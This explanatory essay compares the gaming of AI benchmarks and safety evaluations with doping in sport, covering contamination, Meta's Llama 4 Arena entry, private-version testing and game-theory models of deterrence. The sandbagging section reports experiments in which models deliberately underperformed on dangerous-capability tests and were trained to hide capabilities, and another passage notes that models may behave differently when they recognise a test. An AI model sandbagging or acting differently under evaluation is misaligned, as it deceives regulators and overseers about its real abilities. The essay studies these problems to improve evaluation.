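# Incentives against gaming AI evaluations: lessons from anti-doping enforcement

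## What evaluation gaming is, and how anti-doping works

Evaluation gaming is any step, deliberate or tolerated, that changes an AI model's test result without a matching change in the ability or behaviour being tested. A company games an evaluation if it trains a model on the answers to an exam and then advertises the score, or if it tunes a model to look harmless only during a safety test. Developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, win customers and investment with good results. Each has some reason to inflate its scores if it expects rivals to, although nearly all would be better off with tests that people could trust.

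Elite sport has a similar problem with performance-enhancing drugs, which had become hard to overlook at the Olympics by the 1970s. Sports bodies have tried urine and blood tests, testing without notice, stored samples, long-term biological records and bans that can last for life. Some of these measures worked and others failed badly. Sports bodies now have decades of experience policing competitors who profit from cheating and can often claim it was an accident when caught.

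### What the tests are for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and GSM8K consists of multi-step school mathematics problems. A developer runs its model on the questions and publishes the percentage of correct answers alongside its rivals' scores.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, or behaves in harmful ways. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests at the British government's AI Security Institute of whether a model will sabotage research when it gets the chance.

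Many people act on evaluation results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks and found that benchmarks are deeply embedded in marketing to customers and investors. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Regulators have started to use scores too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine whether a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties. Developers also consult their own safety results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

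Evaluation gaming can raise or lower a score, whereas doping only raises performance. Buyers want to see high scores, but a developer that wants to release its model would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

### The forms of gaming

The most familiar form is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. Such a sharp drop at a single date is hard to explain except by memorization.

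Keeping the questions secret helps, but it isn't a complete defence. A developer can query the same held-out test (one whose questions developers never see) repeatedly, keep the changes that raise the score, and so fit the model to the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this as one of the ways test information reaches a model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a newer route, in which models that can browse find the answers on the live web during the test. This inflates scores even on a benchmark that was clean when its makers built it.

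Training on the test task is subtler. The developer trains a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using its actual questions, much as a school drills pupils on past papers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of computing, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When every model was given the same extra practice on similar tasks, the lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, so most of the apparent progress came from preparation for the test task.

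The researchers also tested whether contamination explained the newer models' lead. The newer models had no significant lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but a lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models were more likely to have become good at multiple choice than to have memorised the answers.

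A developer can also raise a score without changing the model, by choosing which results to report. Training starts from random numbers (a "seed"), and some seeds give higher scores by chance. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in image recognition where picking the best of 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82%. Scores also vary by chance at test time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the best and worst of ten runs can differ by 10%. A developer can publish only the best run without saying anything false about it.

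A developer can also test one model and release another, as Meta did in April 2025 when it entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public ranking. The tested and available models can also diverge gradually without anyone intending it, because companies update the models behind their online services without changing the version number. Leech and colleagues cite a dataset of 63 commercial AI services in which more than 60% changed substantially in performance. A buyer who looks up an old score may therefore be reading about a model that is no longer available.

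The last form of gaming is underperforming on purpose, which researchers often call sandbagging. A model scores below its true ability on a test, by the developer's choice or its own. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities. The models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless general tests. The team also trained models to hide particular capabilities or to hit a chosen score. These results are good evidence that a developer could fool a regulator this way, but no evidence that any developer has.

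### Accident, neglect and intent

An inflated score looks the same from outside whether or not someone planned it. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices and judge that 26 could plausibly be accidental. Of the ten that involve contamination, eight could be accidental, and the two exceptions are rewording test questions in order to train on them and getting hold of private answers. This seems about right, because developers train on terabytes of web text that no one can read in full, and popular benchmarks appear all over the web.

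Neglect falls in between: the developer knows that test questions circulate but doesn't look for them. Looking is feasible, at least for smaller datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Many developers don't do this, or at least don't report it. In an October 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that only 9 of 30 models came with any report on overlap between training and test data.

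The other 21 may have been clean. But a developer that never checks for contamination can truthfully say it knew of none, and it keeps any higher score that contamination produced. Outsiders can rarely prove otherwise, because most leading developers keep their training data secret. Leech and colleagues say they offer no estimate of how common any of these practices are, and the secrecy would make one hard to produce.

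Anti-doping officials face this difficulty too. An athlete who tests positive for a steroid may say it came from a contaminated food supplement, and sometimes that is true.

### Who runs anti-doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded in November 1999, after the International Olympic Committee called a conference in Lausanne because doping threatened the standing of sport. *Sports' Global Anti-Doping Regulatory Regime* (Windholz, 2022) describes WADA as a hybrid. The Olympic movement and governments each provide half of its board and half of its money. WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code and checks that others comply with it. Sports bodies first adopted the Code in 2003, and the latest version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

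The Code applies to athletes through contracts. The Olympic committee and the international federations for each sport sign up to it and bind their member organisations, which bind their clubs, which bind the athletes. Anyone who wants to compete has to accept the Code. Governments support it under a UNESCO convention that 191 states had joined by mid-2021.

National agencies do most of the daily work. Under the Code, they may test their own country's athletes anywhere, and foreign athletes who are in the country. American athletes can be tested on any day of the year, often without warning, according to *Testing & Whereabouts*, a guide for athletes from the US agency, USADA. International federations also test athletes, and at a big event normally only the organiser has authority to test at the venues.

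### From sample to ban

The athlete's urine or blood goes into two containers, the A sample and the B sample. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA) *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), only a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved may establish a positive result, and the athlete has no say in which one. If the laboratory finds a prohibited substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask for analysis of the B sample. A matching result is sufficient proof of a violation. If the athlete waives the B analysis, the A result alone is sufficient. If the B sample does not match, any provisional suspension based on the A sample ends.

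WADA publishes a list of prohibited substances and methods at least once a year. It considers a substance or method for the list if it meets two of three criteria: it can enhance performance, it is a risk to health, or it violates "the spirit of sport". WADA also lists substances that can mask the use of others. The third criterion is vague and open to dispute, but athletes cannot challenge WADA's decision to put something on the list.

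The central anti-doping rule is strict liability. A positive sample is a violation, and the agency need not show that the athlete acted intentionally, carelessly or even knowingly. An athlete who tests positive at a competition in an individual sport automatically loses the result, along with any medal and prize money. Fault mostly affects the length of the ban. The standard ban for the more serious substances is four years. It drops to two if the athlete can show how the substance got into their body and that the violation was unintentional. There is no ban if the athlete proves that they bore no fault at all, for instance because a competitor sabotaged them despite every precaution. Appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne.

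The World Anti-Doping Agency does not normally accept a tainted supplement as grounds for "no fault", because athletes have had ample warning, though a careful athlete may receive only a reprimand. Its definition of "intentional" covers planned cheating and also people who knew of a significant risk of breaking the rules and manifestly disregarded it.

Much of this would carry over to contaminated training data. An organiser could annul a score when test questions turn up in the training set and argue about blame afterwards. The developer would have to explain the contamination, because only it has the records. Developers that scrape the web have had at least as much warning about contamination as athletes who buy vitamins. But for most prohibited substances, any reported amount is a violation, and a similar rule for AI would probably annul a large share of scores on popular benchmarks, because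 it is so hard to keep every trace of them out of training data. The Code sets a minimum level for certain substances, and a rule for AI would need something similar.

### Why competitors might accept such rules

Athletes accept intrusive drug tests, which can include a stranger coming to their home and watching them urinate. The usual explanation is that doping is a collective-action problem, in which people each act in their own interest and the whole group ends up worse off than if everyone had chosen differently. If every sprinter dopes, the finishing order may hardly change and they all take on the health risks, but a sprinter who abstains alone loses. Sprinters who would rather race clean therefore have good reason to accept the tests, as long as their rivals face them too.

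Developers are in much the same position. If they all inflate their scores by five points, the ranking doesn't change and buyers learn to distrust the scores.

### Who is who in AI

The developer corresponds to the athlete, since it makes the choices and collects the rewards. The sample is the model that the developer hands over, ideally with records of its training. Evaluators, the people or bodies that test models, do the work of the laboratory, and some of them work inside the developer's own company. Whoever runs a benchmark or a public ranking is the event organiser. AI has no equivalent of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). Buyers, investors and regulators are the spectators, but they have more at stake than sports fans, who lose little when a doped team wins. A false result on a safety evaluation can hurt even people who never heard of the test.

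AI evaluation has no prohibited list either, and this is its first important difference from anti-doping. Researchers agree that test questions do not belong in training data, but they disagree about whether other practices count as gaming. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice", and remark that what some people see as an unfair advantage, others see as a feature. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats a very similar practice as gaming, namely the suspected selection of training examples that closely resemble those in SWE-Bench, a programming test. Both positions are reasonable. A model that has practised fixing software may be better at fixing software, and it is harder to distinguish that from cramming for the test than to identify a steroid in a laboratory. Some proposals rely on disclosure rather than bans. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for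 example, would have evaluators report what checks they made for contamination and gaming.

The second mismatch is that a model can behave differently when it is tested, while a urine sample has the same chemistry whether or not anyone analyses it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* warns that if models recognise an evaluation and act on it, the result may no longer indicate how they behave in use. An evaluator could then test the right model, follow every procedure correctly, and still record behaviour that users will not see.

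## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: entering many versions and showing the best

In April 2025, Meta entered the public ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models without knowing which is which. The research group LMSYS launched it in May 2023 with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The operator later renamed it LMArena, and then Arena. Visitors write new questions every day, so the Arena should be harder to contaminate than a fixed benchmark.

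### From votes to a rating

A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. Counting each model's share of wins would be misleading, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each competitor a single number for strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, A's chance of winning a vote is

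e^a / (e^a + e^b).

The operator's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It then converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Gaps between the leading models are small. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place.

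### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised one of them, Maverick, for its performance relative to its cost, citing the score of 1417 that "an experimental chat version" had earned on LMArena. That score put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The version of Maverick that anyone could download was a different one. Meta described the rated version in small print as "optimized for conversationality", as The Verge reported in an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

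Users had already noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on the Arena than elsewhere. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary published at the launch, called the entry "sneaky" and the results fake. On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to rate the downloadable version as well. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to please human voters. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version then ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

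Developers can learn what Arena voters like. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well there, whatever the quality of the underlying model. Tuning a model to suit those tastes may make it nicer to talk to, but people who downloaded Maverick because of its score got a version without that tuning.

Meta's staff have given different accounts, partly because they were answering different accusations. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a rumour that the company had trained on benchmark questions, calling it "simply not true", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results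 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview.

LeCun and Al-Dahle could both be right, since a developer can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions. LeCun was leaving Meta to found a start-up and spoke of what "the team" had done, so his account comes from a senior insider with a grievance, but it fits what Meta's own announcement shows about the Arena entry.

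### Twenty-seven private versions

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the Arena leading up to the release. Developers could enter unreleased models under false names, see their ratings and withdraw them without the public ever learning the scores. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, which compete on the Arena. They say they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of their models to voters unusually rarely.

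The study drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The operator's public data leave out private tests, so the team collected about 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and counted a model as Meta's if its answers consistently named Meta. Using the same method, they found 10 private models from Google and none from academic laboratories. A separate ranking for models that handle images had 16 more private models from Meta, which brought Meta's total to 43.

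The count of 27 is probably about right, even though models can be wrong about who made them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes many of the paper's claims, but not that one. These three months covered Meta's preparations for a big launch, so Meta might look less unusual over a whole year.

The researchers could not see the scores of the private versions. Their count shows that Meta had many versions to choose from, but it doesn't show that the model with 1417 points scored highest of the 27.

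### What luck alone can do

Suppose a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1400, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the best of 10 entries will on average be rated 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 will be rated 2.00 too high. Suppose also that a rival's true rating is 1410 and the Arena has measured it exactly.

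| Identical entries | Expected best rating | Chance of outranking the better rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1400 | 16% |
| 10 | 1415 | 82% |
| 27 | 1420 | 99% |

At 3 points per place, the extra 20 points are worth about seven places, and the model hasn't improved at all.

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operator they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

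LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores are not evidence of a difference in quality. That is true, but a customer reading the list would still have seen one copy ranked four models above the other, even though the two were the same model.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, has a better case on the size of the effect. The paper's simulation is hard to rely on because one passage gives the gain as about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives it as about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical entries and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a random error of about 5 points. If so, the best of 27 versions would gain about 10 points, or three places on the leaderboard.

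LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of the disagreement. The paper's simulation drew the versions' ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so its result depends on that choice. The simulation also mixed luck with real differences between versions. LMArena doesn't consider the real differences a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The rating surplus from luck shrinks as people cast new votes, and is expected to fall by half if a model collects as many votes after its release as before.

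This defence is reasonable but has two gaps. Developers announce their scores on launch day, before the new votes come in. And finding the best version only helps customers if the developer releases that version, which Meta did not do.

Rankings can also depend on how many versions each developer is able to test. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several versions, while the stronger family's developer entered only one. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Open access makes the contest fairer, but a company that trains dozens of versions will still benefit more from it than a university group with one.

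### Who gets the data

Private tests also give developers data, because each battle can supply a request from a real user, and models that appear more often collect more of these requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a start-up.

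LMArena countered that open models had 40.9% of the battles, and accused the paper of leaving out well-known ones such as Llama. The paper's own total is close to that, with its two groups of open models adding up to 38.6%. The low figure that LMArena attacked covers only the fully open-source group. LMArena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience.

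Arena data would help a developer prepare because some requests recur. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy with none.

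The 112% gain was on ArenaHard, where GPT-4o judged the answers instead of human voters, and LMArena rightly says that this is a different test from the Arena. The researchers anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this kind of request.

They also checked MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, where scores fell from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it. They conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena, but the MMLU result is weak support for this, because practice at conversation would hardly be expected to help with multiple choice. The experiment does show that training on the test task also works for conversation, and the Arena was giving some developers far more data to train on than others.

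### Entering copies openly

A developer can profit from luck even when every entry is public. Hays and colleagues study this case, with developers allowed to enter several copies of the same model, a practice they call strategic candidacy. Their assumption that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts favours the existing system. Each developer wants to come first on some list, such as all models or all models below a certain price.

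A copy has two effects. It gives the developer a second chance at first place, because it collects its own votes and may score higher by chance. It also changes the competition, since every other model is now compared with it, and this can help or hurt the developer's original entry. The researchers prove that the second effect shrinks as votes accumulate, at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair of models. They then show that copying helps when a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. A model that is sure to lose or sure to win gains nothing from a copy.

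Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires developers to rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them.

Suppose a developer enters two copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1420 and the second 1405, the scores match the ranking and both stand. If the first scores 1405 and the second 1420, both get 1405. Either way, the developer's best score is the first copy's score, so entering the second doesn't help. The researchers prove that a developer can gain very little by doing anything except entering each distinct model once, and that the possible gain shrinks as votes accumulate. In their simulations, the rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers misjudged the order of their own models.

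This rule is elegant, but it would not have prevented what happened with Llama 4. It assumes that every model entered goes public, so a developer could still test 27 versions privately and enter only the one that scored best. To stop that, the organiser would have to collect the ranking before private testing began or publish all the private scores.

### The rules now, and in April 2025

Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every private score and not allow any to be withdrawn. They also asked for a public limit on private versions, and suggested three at a time per developer. The operator has accepted neither proposal. It agreed to keep a public list of retired models after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list had 47.

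The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, deals more directly with what Meta did. To get a score onto the leaderboard before full release, a developer must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. A score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

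These rules make swapping models riskier and lucky scores less rewarding. Private testing is as attractive as before, because developers may still try many versions and withdraw the weak ones without hurting their reputation. Arena also has commercial reasons to keep developers happy. According to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, some of the companies it ranks also pay it for private evaluations.

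Enforcement is easier when a model's weights are public. After Meta released Maverick's weights, LMArena could run the same test on the public version, much as a laboratory tests an athlete's B sample. When a company offers its model only through an online service, LMArena has to rely largely on the company's written assurances.

In April 2025 there was no such written promise to break. The LMSYS (2024) policy, as updated on 31 May 2024, let developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them, and set no limit on how many. It stated that the public leaderboard would list only models that outsiders could use. On a strict reading, that should have kept the experimental Maverick off the list, but the sentence covered only what the operator would publish and placed no duty on developers. The policy also stated that the site would switch to its procedure for public models if a model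 was released during testing, but it did not define when two versions count as the same model. Meta could therefore enter one Maverick, release another and mention the difference in its announcement without breaking any explicit rule. LMArena complained that this "did not match what we expect from model providers", but it had not set out those expectations in its published policy.

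## Why developers who prefer honest tests still game them

Under a stricter Arena policy, Meta would have known what the operator expected, but it would still have had a reason to enter a specially tuned model. Suppose two equally good developers compete for customers who will bring in $100 million of profit and who choose partly by benchmark scores. If both report honest scores, each gets half. If only one games the benchmark, it takes $20 million of profit from its rival. Gaming costs $10 million in staff time, computing and a slightly worse product. If both game, their inflated scores cancel out and they still split the market evenly, but each is $10 million worse off than if both had been honest.

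| Profit in $ millions | B stays honest | B games |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| A games | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

If B stays honest, A earns $60 million by gaming and $50 million by staying honest. If B games, A earns $40 million by gaming and $30 million by staying honest. Gaming therefore earns A an extra $10 million whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both game and earn $40 million each, although each would have earned $50 million if both had stayed honest. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

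The example assumes that scores bring in customers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption. Better models would rank higher and sell more even if customers ignored leaderboards, so the correlation probably overstates how much the score itself affects sales. But gaming a test is still profitable if the higher score brings in more money than the gaming costs.

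### The same dilemma in sport

According to *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023), the philosopher Gunnar Breivik first described doping as a prisoner's dilemma in 1987. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) note that most economists have since modelled it that way, though the choices of testing agencies, organisers and spectators also matter.

In Haugen's version, two equally good athletes compete for one prize, and a doped athlete always beats a clean one. Doping raises an athlete's chance of winning from 50% to 100% if the rival is clean, and from zero to 50% if the rival is doped. Either way, it adds half the prize to the athlete's expected winnings, so the athlete gains by doping whenever half the prize exceeds the expected loss from getting caught.

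Haugen points out that ordinary training has the same structure as doping. If both athletes train, neither gains an advantage and both are tired. Better coaches, diets and running shoes work the same way. Yet nobody wants to ban training, and customers wouldn't want developers to stop improving their models. A dilemma for competitors can be good for everyone else. When oil producers fail to agree on cutting output, for example, drivers get cheap petrol. Gaming is worse because customers get little or nothing from an inflated score and lose a way to compare products.

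Haugen doubts that the dilemma is common in business, because it requires a prize more than twice the cost of competing for it, and returns above 100% are rare in competitive markets. This argument is weaker for AI, because the relevant comparison is between the extra profit from one particular step and the cost of that step, and some forms of gaming cost very little. For example, leaving test questions in the training data costs less than removing them.

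Bird and Wagner (1997), in *Sport as a Common Property Resource*, compare clean sport to a shared resource, such as a fishery, that each user can deplete. In AI, the shared resource is public trust in test scores. Each developer that games a test uses up a little of that trust and keeps all the profit.

Bird and Wagner thought central testing had failed, and proposed a drug diary and enforcement by fellow athletes. No substance would be banned, but athletes would have to record everything they took, and testers would look for substances missing from the diary. Bird and Wagner wanted to build norms against unfair drug use, which they considered the only hope as doping became harder to observe. Their example was golf, where players follow many rules they could break unseen.

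*The peculiar economics of doping in sports* (Tietzel and Muller, 2003) raises an objection to having athletes declare their drug use in a diary. As more athletes openly declare a drug, using it becomes less embarrassing, and those who still abstain fall behind. The list of accepted drugs would keep growing until the diary had in effect legalised doping.

A training diary for AI models would face the same drift, but with less harm. A declared steroid still damages the athlete's body, whereas a buyer who knows that a developer trained on a benchmark can ignore the score. A diary would also avoid having to settle which practices count as gaming, which AI researchers still dispute. But a developer's diary would be harder to check than an athlete's. A urine test can reveal an undeclared drug, but outsiders would struggle to find an undeclared dataset when the developer keeps its training data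 secret.

### When one competitor is better

Equal rivals are a special case. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) studied a contest between a favourite and an underdog, who decide secretly and at the same time whether to take a drug just before they compete. The cost of doping can include health risks, the price of the drug and a bad conscience. An athlete dopes if the drug raises the probability of winning by more than the cost divided by the prize. If the prize is $1 million and doping costs $100,000, the drug must add more than 10 percentage points.

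If two athletes are equally good, doping alone would raise either one's chance of winning by the same amount, so either both dope or neither does. If they are unequal, the drug usually helps the underdog more, because the favourite already wins most of the time. Let F be how much the favourite's chance of winning rises if only the favourite dopes, U how much the underdog's rises if only the underdog does, and k the cost of doping divided by the prize. Both dope if k is below F, and neither dopes if k is above U.

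Between F and U, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The favourite wants to dope only if the underdog does, while the underdog wants to dope only if the favourite doesn't. In equilibrium each therefore dopes some of the time, with these probabilities:

favourite: (U − k) / (U − F)

underdog: (k − F) / (U − F)

Suppose the favourite wins 80% of clean contests, wins every time if only the favourite dopes, and wins 10% if only the underdog dopes. Then F is 0.2 and U is 0.7. If doping costs 40% of the prize (k = 0.4), the favourite dopes 60% of the time and the underdog 40%. The favourite's win rate falls from 80% to 76%, despite doping more often than the underdog. Only the favourite dopes in 36% of contests, which raises the favourite's chance of winning by 20 points. Only the underdog dopes in 16%, which lowers it by 70 points. The favourite dopes more often than the underdog but wins less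 than in clean contests whenever k lies between √(F × U) and (F + U)/2, or between about 0.37 and 0.45 in this example.

Doping seems to be a prisoner's dilemma for some unequal rivals too, although Berentsen writes that it is one only between equals. In Berentsen's own model, unequal rivals also both dope when the drawbacks are small, and both end up worse off, with the same chances of winning as if neither had doped. Most gaming of benchmarks probably fits this case, since it costs little compared with the market at stake.

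The middle range could still matter for AI, because an expected penalty adds to k, the cost of cheating. As k rises from F to U, the favourite cheats less and the underdog cheats more, until k passes U and both stop. A weak penalty could therefore make a ranking less accurate than no penalty. Disqualification also gives even a hopeless underdog a new reason to dope, because the underdog can win if testers catch the favourite. Berentsen proposes punishing winners more heavily than losers.

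### Choosing how much to contaminate

Doping in these models is a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can let more or less test material into its training data. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, describe a family of French and English language models that they built at Inria, a French public research institute. They also set out contamination as a game. Each developer picks a contamination level c between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

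m(c − r) − αc − βp(c) − γ

Here r is the average contamination of the developer's rivals, and m is the value of outscoring them. α is the weight on real quality, which falls as contamination rises. p(c) is the developer's chance of getting caught, and β is the penalty. The last term, γ, is a fixed loss that applies only to developers with some contamination.

If m is no greater than α, an extra bit of score is worth no more than the quality lost to get it, so no developer contaminates. If m is greater than α, a developer that contaminates does so until a little more would add as much to the expected penalty as it brings in. At that point βp′(c) = m − α, where p′(c) is the rate at which the chance of detection rises with contamination. The developer contaminates only if the total gain also covers γ.

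Suppose m is 5, α is 1, β is 10 and γ is 0.1, and the chance of detection is c², where c is the contamination level. Every developer then chooses a contamination level of 0.2, which has a 4% chance of detection. Because their levels are equal, none outscores the others, and each ends up with a payoff of −0.7. If they all used clean data, each would have a payoff of zero, but a developer that cleaned its data alone would fall to −1.

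Under the formula, doubling the penalty halves contamination to 0.1. Multiplying the penalty by five ends contamination, because the small gain that remains doesn't cover the fixed cost. Cutting the value of a higher score from 5 to 2 also ends contamination, with no change in the penalty.

Benchmark designers have some influence over these numbers. Godey and colleagues recommend tests on which contamination gives a smaller advantage or damages the model more. A benchmark with many datasets may also be harder to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures this difficulty by treating datasets as voters and models as candidates, then calculating how many voters a developer must "bribe", by training on them, to come first.

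Godey and colleagues think m is probably greater than α for now, because the field values a lead on well-known benchmarks more than good writing. Their own models give this judgement some support. A version trained on carefully chosen text wrote well but scored poorly. They then made a version called Garlic by deliberately mixing test questions into the last stage of training. Its scores became competitive, and its writing got only moderately worse. But even when test questions made up 75% of the mix, Garlic was only modestly ahead of other open models.

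A developer can also increase contamination unintentionally. Developers use automatic filters to select high-quality web pages. Godey and colleagues tested four such filters by hiding 35 benchmark questions among about 100,000 web documents. The filter used to build the training data for OLMo 2, an openly documented model, ranked every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. A developer that kept only the top 5% of pages would make any leaked questions about 20 times as common in its data.

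This may help explain why the team found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. The 24% is a rough estimate, since some questions are so generic ("Which of the following statements is true?") that a match means little. Still, a developer that chooses its filter by benchmark scores will tend to choose one that lets test questions through, even if nobody intends to cheat.

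In the Gaperon game, rivals' contamination lowers a developer's payoff but doesn't change its best choice. The Gaperon team, however, decided against removing test questions from their training data because they would be comparing their models with others whose makers had not cleaned their data thoroughly. Their expectations about rivals clearly affected their decision, an effect the straight-line formula leaves out.

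### Detection, penalties and what rivals do

A rational rule-breaker is deterred when the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Tietzel and Muller illustrate this with ice hockey, where players used to go without helmets to avoid a disadvantage, although most said they wanted a rule making helmets compulsory. A missing helmet is easy to see, so even a small penalty would have been enough to enforce such a rule. Doping is hard to detect and the prizes are large, so even severe penalties may fail.

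In the table at the start of this section, gaming earns a developer an extra $10 million. Suppose the penalty, including fines and lost business, is $40 million. If investigators catch 10% of gaming, the expected penalty is $4 million, so gaming is still profitable. If they catch 40%, the expected penalty is $16 million, so gaming loses money. To deter gaming at a 10% detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, which is all the profit in the market. At a 40% rate, it would only have to exceed $25 million.

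Better detection therefore looks more promising than repeatedly raising fines, but Godey and colleagues know of no method that can identify mild contamination with great confidence.

The penalty also has to fall on the people who decide whether to game the test. A company may lose money from a scandal years after the manager who wanted the high score has collected a bonus and left. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) studies a similar problem in sport, where coaches and doctors are often involved in doping. In its laboratory experiment, holding contestants jointly liable with the people who influence them significantly reduced cheating when fines were high.

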